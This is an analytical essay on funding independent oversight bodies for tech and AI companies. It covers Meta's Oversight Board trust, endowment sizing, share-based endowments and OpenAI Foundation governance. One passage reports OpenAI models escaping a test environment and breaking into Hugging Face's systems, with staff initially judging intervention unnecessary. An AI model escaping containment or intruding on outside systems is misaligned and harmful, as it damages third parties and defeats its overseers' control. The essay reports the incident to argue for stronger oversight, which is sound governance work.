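Both arrangements usually rely on an irrevocable trust. The company signs a trust agreement and transfers money to trustees, who become its legal owners but may spend it only on the trust's purpose. The company cannot take the money back, and if it later fails, its creditors generally can't reach the fund either. However, a US bankruptcy court can reverse a gift made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was already insolvent when it paid, and state law may allow older gifts to be reversed. Even so, the guardian is much safer than an unsecured creditor, who might recover 20 cents on the dollar.

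Delaware lets a trust's founder split the work between several trustees. For example, a bank might hold and invest the money while a group of individuals decides how to spend it. The founder can also change, and in some cases remove, the trustees' legal duties to suit the trust's purpose (Business Law Today, 2019).

Facebook, now Meta, chose this structure for the Oversight Board in October 2019. The company said in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) that the trust would help the Board safeguard its ability to make independent decisions. The trust owns a separate company that signs contracts with the Board's members and employs its staff.

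### Who controls the Oversight Board's trust

Meta gave up its interest in the money but kept a good deal of influence over how the trust works. The table summarizes the December 2025 agreement published by the Oversight Board.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Returning money to Meta | Nobody. Meta and any other donor gave up that right. |
| Adding money | Each donor chooses. The trustees may recommend a top-up, which Meta may refuse. |
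| Spending on the Board | The individual trustees, who also serve as managers of the company that runs the Board |
| Investments | The bank or trust company proposes a yearly plan. Meta and the individual trustees must both agree to it. |
| Appointing the individual trustees | Meta |
| Changing the agreement, forming a new company or moving money to a similar trust | The individual trustees, with Meta's consent |
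| Leftover money, if the purpose becomes impossible | Goes to free-expression organizations that Meta and the individual trustees choose |

The power to appoint trustees is probably the most important one Meta kept. An individual trustee earns $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and in the first six or twelve months of a renewed one. The length of the early period is unclear because the published text runs "six" and "twelve" together, apparently through an editing slip. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta can dismiss a trustee in this way during a third to a half of each one.

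The six trustees named in the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. People with such reputations may be hard to intimidate, but a company that can't take its money back could still appoint trustees who are slow to spend it. The model guardian should therefore choose its own trustees, or leave the choice to an outside body such as a university or a court.

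Meta can also demand any of the trust's assets in exchange for others of equal value. The stated aim is to make Meta the trust's owner for US income tax purposes. Meta then pays the tax on the trust's earnings, and it has waived any right to reimbursement. The trustees decide whether the replacement assets are worth as much and can pay for an independent valuation. If Meta gave up the right to swap assets, which takes 30 days' notice, the trust would presumably have to pay its own tax.

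The agreement gives the trustees no right to a renewal. It doesn't require anyone to contribute more money, except that Meta must cover certain insurance premiums if the trust can't. If the trustees recommend a top-up, Meta may accept or reject it in its "sole and absolute discretion". A binding promise to renew would need a separate contract.

If the trust holds $40 million and the Board issues a ruling that Meta hates, the trust still holds $40 million the next day, but Meta can decide never to add more. Meta could also make the existing money less useful by cooperating less, because the Board depends on the company to carry out its decisions.

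### What Meta promised and what it paid

The Oversight Board announced in 2022 that Meta would contribute $150 million, on top of the $130 million announced in 2019. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the new money as a three-year commitment, which averages $50 million a year.

Accounts of the 2024 commitment conflict. Rooprai (2026), in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, cites a Board blog post for a promise of at least $30 million a year over three years, or at least $90 million in all. But in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, describes a single $30 million contribution, which he says topped up the trust so that the Board had funding through 2027.

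Both accounts could be right. If the trust still had about $60 million from earlier rounds, a $30 million top-up would have let it spend $30 million a year for three years. The Board's total receipts also fit Neal's version better. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, repeats the technology site Engadget's figure of over $280 million. The 2019 and 2022 contributions add up to exactly $280 million. Another $30 million would make $310 million, while another $90 million would make $370 million, an odd total to describe as "over $280 million".

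In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year. Its unnamed sources said Meta had signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028 and might stop paying after that. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that the news came at the end of a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its moderation system.

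A cut in 2026 is hard to explain if the trust already held all the money for that year. Meta may have been paying in yearly installments and reduced one, or it may have persuaded the trustees to spend less so the fund would last longer. The reports don't establish which. The difference matters because an irrevocable trust protects only the money the company has already paid into it.

Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* suggests that Meta pays the Board in installments. An unnamed person familiar with the Board said Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future. Meta's spokesperson insisted that "nothing has changed" and cited earlier coverage of its pledge to fund the Board until the end of 2028.

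On May 28 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced more funding in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. He gave no amount but said the money would secure the Board's operations through 2028. Reuters later put it at $13 million. According to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, the funding came as a surprise. Carozza wrote that the money "will go into" the trust, so at least part of it had not yet been paid in when he announced it.

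| Announced or reported | Promised | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Apparently all of it |
| July 2022 | $150 million over three years | Apparently all of it |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years, or a single $30 million | $30 million, by Neal's account |
| April 2026 | A reduced payment for 2028, amount not stated | Half, according to one unnamed source |
| May 2026 | $13 million, to keep the Board running through 2028 | Not established |

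It is unclear whether the $13 million included the missing half of the 2028 payment or came on top of it. If $13 million was all the new money for 2028, Meta's yearly support had fallen by about three-quarters from the $50 million average of the 2022 commitment.

In April 2024, more than a year before the three-year commitment was due to end, the Board was preparing to lay off staff. In a statement carried by Recruiting News Network at the time, Neal said the Board was "fully confident" Meta would provide more funding. A guardian with fixed-term funding has to plan for the possibility that nobody will renew it, so it may stop hiring or avoid long investigations while it still has cash. If winding down properly takes a year, a five-year trust pays for about four years of normal work.

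### Criticism and the funding calendar

The Board's public statements show no obvious sign that it criticized Meta less as a renewal approached, which it might have done if it feared for its money. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for advice on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Board called the decision "disappointing". Meta announced the $150 million two months later. The two sides may already have agreed on the money by May, so this doesn't prove that the Board risked its funding.

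The Board's harshest criticism came in April 2025, when by Neal's account it had more than two and a half years of funding left. It accused Meta of acting "hastily" in ending its US fact-checking program and relaxing its rules on immigration and gender identity. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the Board urged Meta to consider the "potential adverse effects". Having years of funding left may have made this criticism easier, but the subject was also much bigger than an ordinary dispute over a deleted post.

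Reports of cuts came a year later. Platformer's sources said Meta was moving safety work from people to automated systems and saving money for AI infrastructure. Meta might have cut the Board's budget for those reasons even if the Board had praised every change. Two weeks before the cuts became public, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight."

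After the May top-up, the Board kept criticizing Meta. A September news report, *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026), says the Board warned against ending independent fact-checks as Meta prepared to test a replacement in 16 South American countries. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October the Board sharply criticized Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and about Brazil's election. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches.

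These statements make it unlikely that the funding talks silenced the Board, but it may still have held back in less visible ways. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, so it could avoid an awkward subject without outsiders being able to tell. It could also soften an opinion before publishing it. A researcher with access to the appeals could rate how embarrassing each one was for Meta and check whether the Board picked fewer of the most embarrassing ones in the last year of each funding period. But Meta has renewed the funding only three times, so even that study would provide weak evidence.

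Meta could also affect the Board's work without altering the Board's trust. Platformer's sources said Meta had recently referred fewer cases and policy questions to it. Meta referred only eight of the cases in the 2024 total, so the Board can find plenty of individual posts to review without Meta's help. Broad policy questions are harder to replace because the Board needs to know what rules the company is considering.

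### The size of an endowment

An endowment would free the guardian from renewal talks, but it takes far more money at the start. The calculation is:

**capital = yearly budget ÷ sustainable real spending rate**

"Real" means after inflation. Suppose a $200 million fund earns 7 percent, or $14 million, in a year when prices rise by 3 percent. The trustees have to leave $6 million in the fund to preserve its buying power, and they can spend the other $8 million, or 4 percent of the capital. If that happens every year and the budget rises with prices, the fund never runs out.

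To spend $8 million a year at a spending rate of 4 percent, the model guardian needs an endowment of $200 million. It also needs the $30 million contest reserve, which has to stay in safe investments that the trustees can sell quickly, so the total is $230 million. At a spending rate of 3 percent, the guardian needs $267 million, or $297 million with the reserve. At 5 percent, it needs $160 million, or $190 million with the reserve.

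These totals cover only one serious dispute. If the guardian faced one every ten years, it would have to set aside an average of $3 million a year to rebuild the reserve. At 4 percent, that requires another $75 million of capital, which raises the total to $305 million. A company could instead promise by contract to refill the reserve, but the guardian would then depend on the company for money again just after fighting it.

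The formula also assumes that the guardian's costs rise no faster than consumer prices. If they rise faster, the trustees have to subtract the difference from the spending rate. For example, if prices rise by 3 percent a year and the pay of lawyers and AI researchers rises by 5 percent, the difference is 2 percentage points. A fund with a real return of 4 percent can then sustain a starting spending rate of only about 2 percent, and the guardian needs an endowment of $400 million.

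Tax has a similar effect. If tax took a fifth of the fund's 7 percent return, the trustees would have 5.6 percent left, or 2.6 percent after inflation, and would need about $308 million. A company that agrees to pay the tax, as Meta does, therefore makes a valuable contribution beyond the headline amount. The trust agreement should prevent the company from ending that arrangement on its own.

At 4 percent a year, the $280 million from Meta's first two rounds of payments would have supported an annual budget of $11.2 million indefinitely. An annual budget of $30 million would have required a $750 million endowment. Meta instead funded a larger institution for several years, which had the staff to handle many more cases but had to go back to Meta for more money.

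The cost of an endowment to a company depends on what else it would do with the money. If the company could earn a real return of 4 percent elsewhere, paying $8 million a year forever would cost it as much in present value as paying $200 million today. But a fast-growing company may expect to earn 10 percent. At that rate, the future payments are worth only $80 million to the company, so an endowment would cost it $120 million more than paying annually. A company may decline to endow its guardian for this reason even if it intends to keep paying.

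### Is 4 percent a safe rate?

Endowments commonly pay out roughly 3 to 5 percent of their value a year. US colleges have recently spent an average of just under 5 percent of their endowments a year. Federal law requires most private grantmaking foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. US tax regulations treat a yearly payment of 3 to 5 percent of a trust's value as a reasonable measure of its income.

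If a guardian's company will never pay again, 4 percent is a reasonable spending rate to plan on, and 3 percent is safer. The experience of colleges and foundations doesn't prove that such a guardian could spend 5 percent forever. Colleges keep receiving gifts from former students, which can make up for a year of poor returns or overspending, but this guardian would have no such help. Congress designed the rule for foundations to get money to charities, not to preserve capital. A 5 percent rate makes more sense if the guardian can raise other money or the founders accept that the fund may shrink.

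Poor early returns can upset the plan even if the spending rate was sensible. The table assumes that the fund, excluding the reserve, loses a quarter of its real value in its first year and still pays the $8 million budget at the end of that year. After that, it earns a real return equal to the spending rate.

| Spending rate | Starting capital | Left after the first year | Budget at the same rate | How long the full $8 million would last |
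|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | $267 million | $192 million | $5.8 million | 43 years |
| 4% | $200 million | $142 million | $5.7 million | 32 years |
| 5% | $160 million | $112 million | $5.6 million | 25 years |

At 4 percent, the trustees could cut the budget to $5.7 million and preserve what was left. But the model guardian needs $6.2 million even if it stops all independent testing and searches for directors and members. The trustees could instead keep spending $8 million and hope that markets recover, but if they didn't, the fund would run out in about three decades.

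The timing of a loss matters even when the average return doesn't change. Suppose two $200 million funds each pay $8 million a year and earn a real average of 4 percent over 20 years. If one loses 25 percent in its first year and earns 5.8 percent in each of the other 19, it ends with about $150 million. If the other has the same returns but takes the loss in its last year, it ends with about $232 million. After an early loss, the trustees have to sell investments at low prices to pay salaries, and the money they spend can't benefit from the recovery.

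Many endowments reduce the shock by spending a percentage of their average value over several years. With a three-year average, the model guardian could budget about $7.2 million after the fall instead of $5.7 million. This gives it time to cut costs gradually, but delays the full cut if the market doesn't recover. Keeping two years of expenses in cash or short-term government bonds would let the trustees avoid selling shares when prices are lowest, but would lower returns in normal years.

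### A $40 million trust

A fixed-term trust of $40 million pays the model guardian's $8 million annual budget for five years. If the trustees invest it cautiously, interest should roughly cover inflation. In a dispute costing $23 million a year, the same fund lasts about 21 months, less than the two years the dispute is expected to take. If the dispute begins after three calm years, only $16 million remains, enough for about eight months.

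A company that wanted to avoid a confrontation could wait until the later years of the trust. Adding the $30 million reserve makes this tactic much less effective. The combined $70 million would pay for a two-year dispute and leave $24 million, enough for three years of routine work. Even if the dispute came in the fourth and fifth years, the guardian could finish it, though it would then have no money left.

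The company could also top up the trust every January to keep five years of routine money in it. If the company skipped a payment, the guardian would still have four years to challenge the decision or look for another source. That is a much better position than the Oversight Board's in 2026, when it was negotiating over money for a period less than two years away.

Terms between five years and forever can also be useful. With a real return of 4 percent, about $109 million would pay $8 million a year for 20 years. A full endowment would need another $91 million to cover all the years after that. A founder who doubts that the company will exist in 2046, or that it will still need the same guardian, might reasonably stop at 20 years.

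### Objections to endowments

The case for an endowment is strongest when every likely funder has an interest in the results. *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a research institute to study whether AI companies' safety frameworks constrain them, and recommends an irrevocable endowment so that the funder has no leverage over the research. It notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, that the University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and that industry-funded bodies tend toward consensus.

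Money alone wouldn't have solved all these problems. The paper attributes the risk at universities to institutional politics, and a host university can close even a well-funded institute. The paper therefore also proposes that the new institute govern itself. Much of a guardian's work depends on access to one company, which is a further weakness that a research institute may not share.

An obvious objection to an endowment is that it locks up capital. If a guardian spends $8 million a year from a $200 million endowment, 96 percent of the money is not spent on the mission in any given year. The company could use that money to hire safety researchers, and a small company might not be able to spare it at all. The guardian's founders have to decide how much they value protection from future managers they may not trust. Most of the endowment is wasted if they trust the company to keep funding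 the guardian for the next 20 years. But if they expect a serious conflict with management within five years, the endowment may be more useful than even a safety team with a large budget, because management can dissolve the team.

The company might also cease to exist while the guardian still has a large endowment. The trust agreement should name an alternative use for the money in advance, such as research into the same risks. It shouldn't return the money to the company or its stockholders, because they would then gain $200 million if the guardian failed. The Oversight Board's agreement avoids giving Meta that incentive by sending any leftover money to free-expression organizations, though Meta helps to choose them.

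Founders may also define the purpose too narrowly. The Oversight Board wanted to advise AI companies, but Engadget reported, according to Tolomia, that this would require changing the Board's legal documents and that Meta had not moved the process forward. Platformer mentioned the possibility of the trust creating a new body to work for other technology platforms. Under the trust agreement, the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or change the purpose, so Meta can veto new uses of money it no longer owns.

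A guardian's founders can avoid some of this by describing the risk they care about instead of a particular product. "Oversee the safety of the company's chatbots" might become outdated within a few years, while "reduce severe risks from the company's AI systems" would probably last longer. The trustees should also be able to update the purpose with the approval of a court or the trust's enforcer, without asking the company. This power should be limited because trustees who can rewrite the purpose at will could turn the guardian into something its founders never wanted.

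Secure money may also make trustees complacent. A guardian that has to ask for funds every few years must explain what it has achieved and may drop work that nobody finds useful. Neal said the Oversight Board's budget cuts helped it to "prioritize the most impactful aspects of its work". He had good reason to present the cuts favorably, but budget pressure can force an organization to make choices it has been avoiding. Trustees with a permanent income could keep a weak director for years, commission reports that nobody reads and let the fund grow instead of starting a difficult case.

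This resembles Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter's warning, drawn from the Ben & Jerry's dispute, about guardians who are too secure. Someone other than the company should provide the discipline. For example, an outside panel could review the model guardian every seven years, looking at which rights it used, what it spent and whether its members did their jobs. The panel could replace any who hadn't, but it couldn't return money to the company or cut the budget. At $500,000 a review, this would cost about $71,000 a year. The company could submit evidence like anyone else, but it shouldn't choose the panel.

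Staged funding addresses the worry that founders might give $200 million to an untested body. The company could pay $67 million at the start, then again after three years and after six, while continuing to pay the routine budget under contract until the last installment arrived. If the company broke its promises after the first installment, the guardian could spend $2.7 million a year indefinitely at 4 percent, or keep its full $8 million budget for about ten years. If the company broke them after the second, the guardian could keep its full budget for about 28 years.

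Each installment gives the company another chance to withhold money, so the conditions for payment need as much care as the amounts. A condition such as "satisfactory performance" would let management judge the guardian just before a large payment. It would be better to use conditions that an outsider can check, such as published accounts and a working majority of members. The outside panel could delay an installment if it found serious misuse, but the company would still have to transfer the money to an independent custodian on the original date. Neither side would then gain by prolonging the dispute, because the company would already have paid and the guardian couldn't spend the money until the panel was satisfied.

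## Endowing the guardian with the company's own shares

A company that doesn't want to part with $200 million in cash can give its guardian shares instead. The existing stockholders fund the gift through dilution, meaning each owns a slightly smaller fraction of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, $200 million is about 0.02 percent of the company.

Shares suit younger companies too. A start-up worth $1 billion could hardly spare $200 million, but it could give its guardian 1 percent of its stock, worth $10 million. If the share price later rose twentyfold, the guardian would have its full $200 million endowment. The stockholders bear the cost by giving up the future growth of the shares they hand over.

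The drawback is that the guardian gets poorer whenever the share price falls, even if its own work caused the fall.

### What an intervention costs the guardian

Suppose the model guardian's whole $200 million endowment is company stock. The guardian learns that a new product failed an important safety test and wins a court order delaying the release, and the share price drops by 20 percent. The endowment loses $40 million, or five years of the guardian's routine budget. At a spending rate of 4 percent, the remaining $160 million supports $6.4 million a year, barely more than the guardian's stripped-down budget of $6.2 million, which includes no independent testing. If the $30 million contest reserve was also in stock, it has shrunk to $24 million at the start of a dispute.

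Nobody at the company has to threaten the guardian or delay a payment to cause this loss. The members can calculate the loss before they decide whether to go to court. If the guardian instead had a diversified endowment with 1 percent of it in the company's stock, the same fall would cost it only $400,000.

The conflict would be worse if the members owned the shares personally. If the share price falls, none of them loses any savings, but they might have to dismiss analysts or cancel next year's tests, and they probably care about both.

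Company stock also tends to lose value when a guardian has the most to do. A company that is losing customers to a rival has more reason to rush its testing, and its guardian would have less money to check the results.

### Turning shares into cash

Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so a guardian that holds their stock has to sell some of it to pay salaries. In a year when its shares were worth $200 million, the model guardian would sell 4 percent of them to raise $8 million. If the price halved, it would have to sell 8 percent to raise the same amount, and it would own fewer shares if the price recovered.

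Before a company lists on an exchange, its shares may have no buyers, or the company may have the right to approve any sale. A guardian that needs the finance department's permission to sell is almost as dependent on the company as one that waits for a quarterly payment. Even after a listing, early holders often have to wait about six months to sell.

The guardian's information rights also restrict when it can sell its shares. A guardian that reads unpublished test results has inside information, and US law forbids it to trade on that information. If it learns that a major product is unsafe, it can't sell until the news comes out, and by then the shares are worth less. US securities rules let an insider partly solve this problem by adopting a written plan for automatic sales while it has no inside information. A guardian with constant access to the company might rarely be free of inside information,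 so it should adopt the plan when it receives the shares, before it sees any test results.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation is by far the largest example of a guardian with shares in the company it oversees. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation ended that year with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

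Those rights are presumably the warrant the Foundation received in the restructuring. A warrant is a right to obtain shares on set terms. This one gives the Foundation an undisclosed number of extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that this would encourage the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution, and might bias decisions about releasing models.

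The warrant rewards risk as well as speed. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly make OpenAI's shares worth eight times as much, while a reckless one has an even chance of multiplying their value by 14 or by only two. Both plans multiply the value by eight on average, so the Foundation's ordinary shares give it no reason to prefer either. But the warrant would pay only if the value rose 14-fold, so a foundation that considered only its own wealth would choose the reckless plan.

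The Foundation is so rich that it could still pay for oversight if the share price fell. If its equity lost 20 percent, or $28 billion, an $8 million oversight budget would still be less than a hundredth of 1 percent of what remained. But the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable plans. The loss would be larger than the $25 billion it has committed to curing diseases and to technical work on AI resilience. Directors who care about that work have an honorable reason to hesitate before stopping a release, which may make it harder for them to recognize the conflict of interest.

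### What the Foundation can do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out most of the Foundation's known powers, and Delaware's statement has similar terms.

| Subject | The Foundation's power | Limit |
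|---|---|---|
| Company directors | It alone appoints them, and it can remove them. | Two-thirds of the stockholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. |
| Mission and structure | The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new stock that votes for directors. | It keeps these rights only while it holds its Class N stock, though nobody else can make it give that stock up. |
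| Safety and security | Its Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. | OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right. |
| Resources | The company must provide staff, research and technology free of charge. | The duty covers what the Foundation "reasonably requires", and this contract isn't public either. |

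The company's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, not the stockholders' financial interests. In other decisions, such as lobbying, they balance the two, like the directors of any public benefit corporation.

OpenAI's clause on resources is unusually strong. If the Foundation and the company can't agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, has to rely on a promise that lets the company refuse "clearly unreasonable" expense. But OpenAI's clause mainly covers services, so it may not cover an outside law firm hired to sue OpenAI. If it doesn't, the Foundation would have to pay the firm itself, which it can easily afford.

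### Staff and money for oversight

The Foundation has spent little of its wealth so far. EconoTimes puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, spread over more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's stake, by then worth close to $200 billion, while a private foundation would have to pay out about 5 percent, or $10 billion.

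Most of the OpenAI Foundation's visible activity is grantmaking. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. Its home page lists three priority programs, on life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy, none of which is oversight of OpenAI.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Its hires so far include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads life sciences. In September, the Not For Private Gain campaign found no public evidence that anyone on the staff worked on oversight of the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. The members of the Safety and Security Committee serve part-time. The campaign opposed the restructuring and wants more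 disclosure, so it has reason to stress what is missing. OpenAI may also have assigned employees to the committee without announcing it.

Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supports the campaigners' reading. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A guardian needs people who can tell whether the company's safety work is good enough, though it doesn't need its own research laboratory.

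Such people might have helped in an incident that summer. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee before the break-in. An analyst who worked for the committee and could read the incident reports might have raised the alarm in June, while part-time directors would have depended on the company to tell them.

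The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial that it had formally asked for two delays to model releases and had caused others by requesting more data. He said that nobody had pushed back. A very large stake in OpenAI therefore didn't stop the Foundation from slowing the company down. But the testimony doesn't establish how long the delays were or how much money they cost, and a one-week delay to a minor model would be weak evidence that the Foundation would put its mission ahead of the value of its stake.

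The Foundation could easily afford proper oversight. The model guardian's entire routine budget equals 0.8 percent of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year. So if the Foundation really has no oversight staff, lack of money isn't the reason.

### Directors who serve on both boards

A likelier reason is that the Foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

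This weakens most of the powers in the table. A director who thinks the company needs closer supervision would have to supervise himself. If the Foundation asked for ten analysts and the company refused, nearly the same people would be on both sides of the disagreement, and the Foundation's right to the final word would mean little. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

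Both attorneys general also wanted more separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation has one year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, so neither counts toward that requirement. Each runs a company that OpenAI's website features as a customer.

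Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, may be the second separate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on September 9 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and mentioned no role on the company's board. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. Someone who believes that will probably not worry much about the price of the Foundation's shares. Choosing such directors may reduce the conflict as much as changing the Foundation's investments would, but two separate directors are still a small minority of its board.

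### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026 also holds company stock for the public good, but Anthropic owns and controls the fund, whereas the Foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic said it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

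The fund was to start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, if stockholders approved. The board may, but does not have to, add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If the value tripled, the fund could reach 13 percent with each rise measured against the original baseline, or 9 percent with each rise measured from the previous step.

Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Unless the fund's documents provide otherwise, Anthropic's board presumably decides both. Anthropic has therefore not given the shares away the way Meta gave away the money it put into the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust.

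The announcement does not make the fund a budget for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the Trust may influence the fund indirectly through the directors it elects. Providing a budget would take little, since less than half of 1 percent of the fund's initial stake, at the May valuation, would cover the model guardian's endowment and reserve. Anthropic would do better to sell the shares first and put the cash in a separate irrevocable trust, because giving the trustees shares would undo its decision that they should have no financial interest in the company.

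### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Foundations have owned controlling stakes in large companies for decades without obvious harm. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In the United States, a trust for the Milton Hershey School, which educates children from poor families, holds most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. Both companies pay dividends, so neither owner has to sell shares to fund its work.

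Their purposes fit well with profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists partly to give its companies a stable basis for business and research, and it also makes scientific and humanitarian grants. In October 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak, the foundation pushed for a new board, and its own chair took over as the company's chair. The intervention was forceful, but it aimed to make the company more successful, which served both the foundation's income and its mission.

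An AI company's guardian may have to decide whether the company should stop selling a popular product. The Hershey trustees, who need chocolate profits to run a school, don't have to make that decision, so these two examples are weak evidence of how an AI company's guardian would behave.

Hershey shows how hard it can be for a guardian to sell its shares. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company because too much of the school's wealth depended on one stock. Local people feared for their jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the sale, which the trustees then abandoned. A guardian that plans to diversify later may find that employees, politicians or the company itself have come to depend on it keeping its shares.

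### Could a stake improve the guardian's judgment?

Owning stock might help a guardian take the cost of its decisions seriously. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter complained that the Ben & Jerry's directors could impose large losses on Unilever without sharing them. A guardian that loses $40 million when the share price falls by 20 percent has a reason to ask whether a shorter delay or a smaller release would be enough. It also gains from preventing a scandal that would have driven customers away.

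But the share price reflects only the harm the company will have to pay for. Suppose that delaying a product's release would cost the company $20 billion, and that releasing it on schedule carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion. The company's expected loss from the accident is $10 billion, half the cost of the delay, so its stockholders would rather release the product. The expected loss to society, including the company, is $100 billion, five times the cost of the delay.

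If the accident would cost the company $300 billion, its expected loss would be $30 billion and the stockholders would want the delay too. Stock therefore gives a guardian good incentives when the company bears most of the damage, but bad ones when most of it falls on outsiders, which is the case Anthropic designed its Trust for.

A guardian can learn how much a delay would cost the company without sharing in the loss. The company could submit a written estimate before each major decision, and the guardian could hire an economist to check it. At $50,000 a review, four reviews a year would add $200,000 to the model guardian's annual budget.

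### Reducing the conflict

The simplest remedy is for the guardian to sell the shares. The model guardian's $200 million would be a tiny part of a very large listed company, so once it was free to sell, it could soon sell everything without much effect on the price. If restrictions forced it to spread the sales evenly over five years, it would sell $40 million of stock a year at a steady price. Each year of sales would reduce the possible loss from a 20 percent fall by $8 million, or one year's routine budget. A fixed schedule also prevents anyone from reading a sale as a sign that the guardian has found something alarming.

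The OpenAI Foundation can't sell so quickly. OpenAI is still private, and even after a listing, a stake of almost $200 billion might be hard to sell. Selling a twentieth of the stake each year would raise about $10 billion a year at that valuation. The foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, because that power comes from its Class N stock and not from the size of its stake.

But selling shares would make it easier for other stockholders to remove the directors the Foundation appoints. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the others need about 90 percent of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10 percent, they would need only 74 percent. The Foundation could ask OpenAI to abolish the stockholders' removal power before it sold much stock, though investors would probably want something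 in return.

The guardian can let an outside firm with no access to its confidential work decide when to sell the shares. This reduces the problem of inside information and stops the members from waiting for a better price. But the members still know what they gave the firm, so until it has sold most of the shares, they can estimate their losses from the published share price.

A company can endow its guardian with non-voting shares without giving it more control, and the guardian can sell them without losing any, as long as its powers come from a separate share. Investors are willing to hold such stock. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares alongside its stock offering. Anthropic calls these shares Class N, which is also OpenAI's name for the stock that controls its board. Non-voting shares lose as much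 value in a crash as voting shares, so they don't reduce the guardian's incentive to protect the price.

A ring-fenced oversight fund is probably the best option for a guardian that also makes grants. The OpenAI Foundation could sell $230 million of stock, about 0.14 percent of its holdings at the end of 2025, and put the proceeds in a diversified fund that it could spend only on overseeing the company. The fund would pay for analysts and lawyers whatever happened to OpenAI's share price or the grants budget.

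The conflict would remain if the people who controlled the fund were also responsible for the other $167 billion. The fund's managers should be safety committee members who have no part in grantmaking and no seat on the company's board. They could then hire staff and commission tests without asking permission from directors who might not want to know the results.

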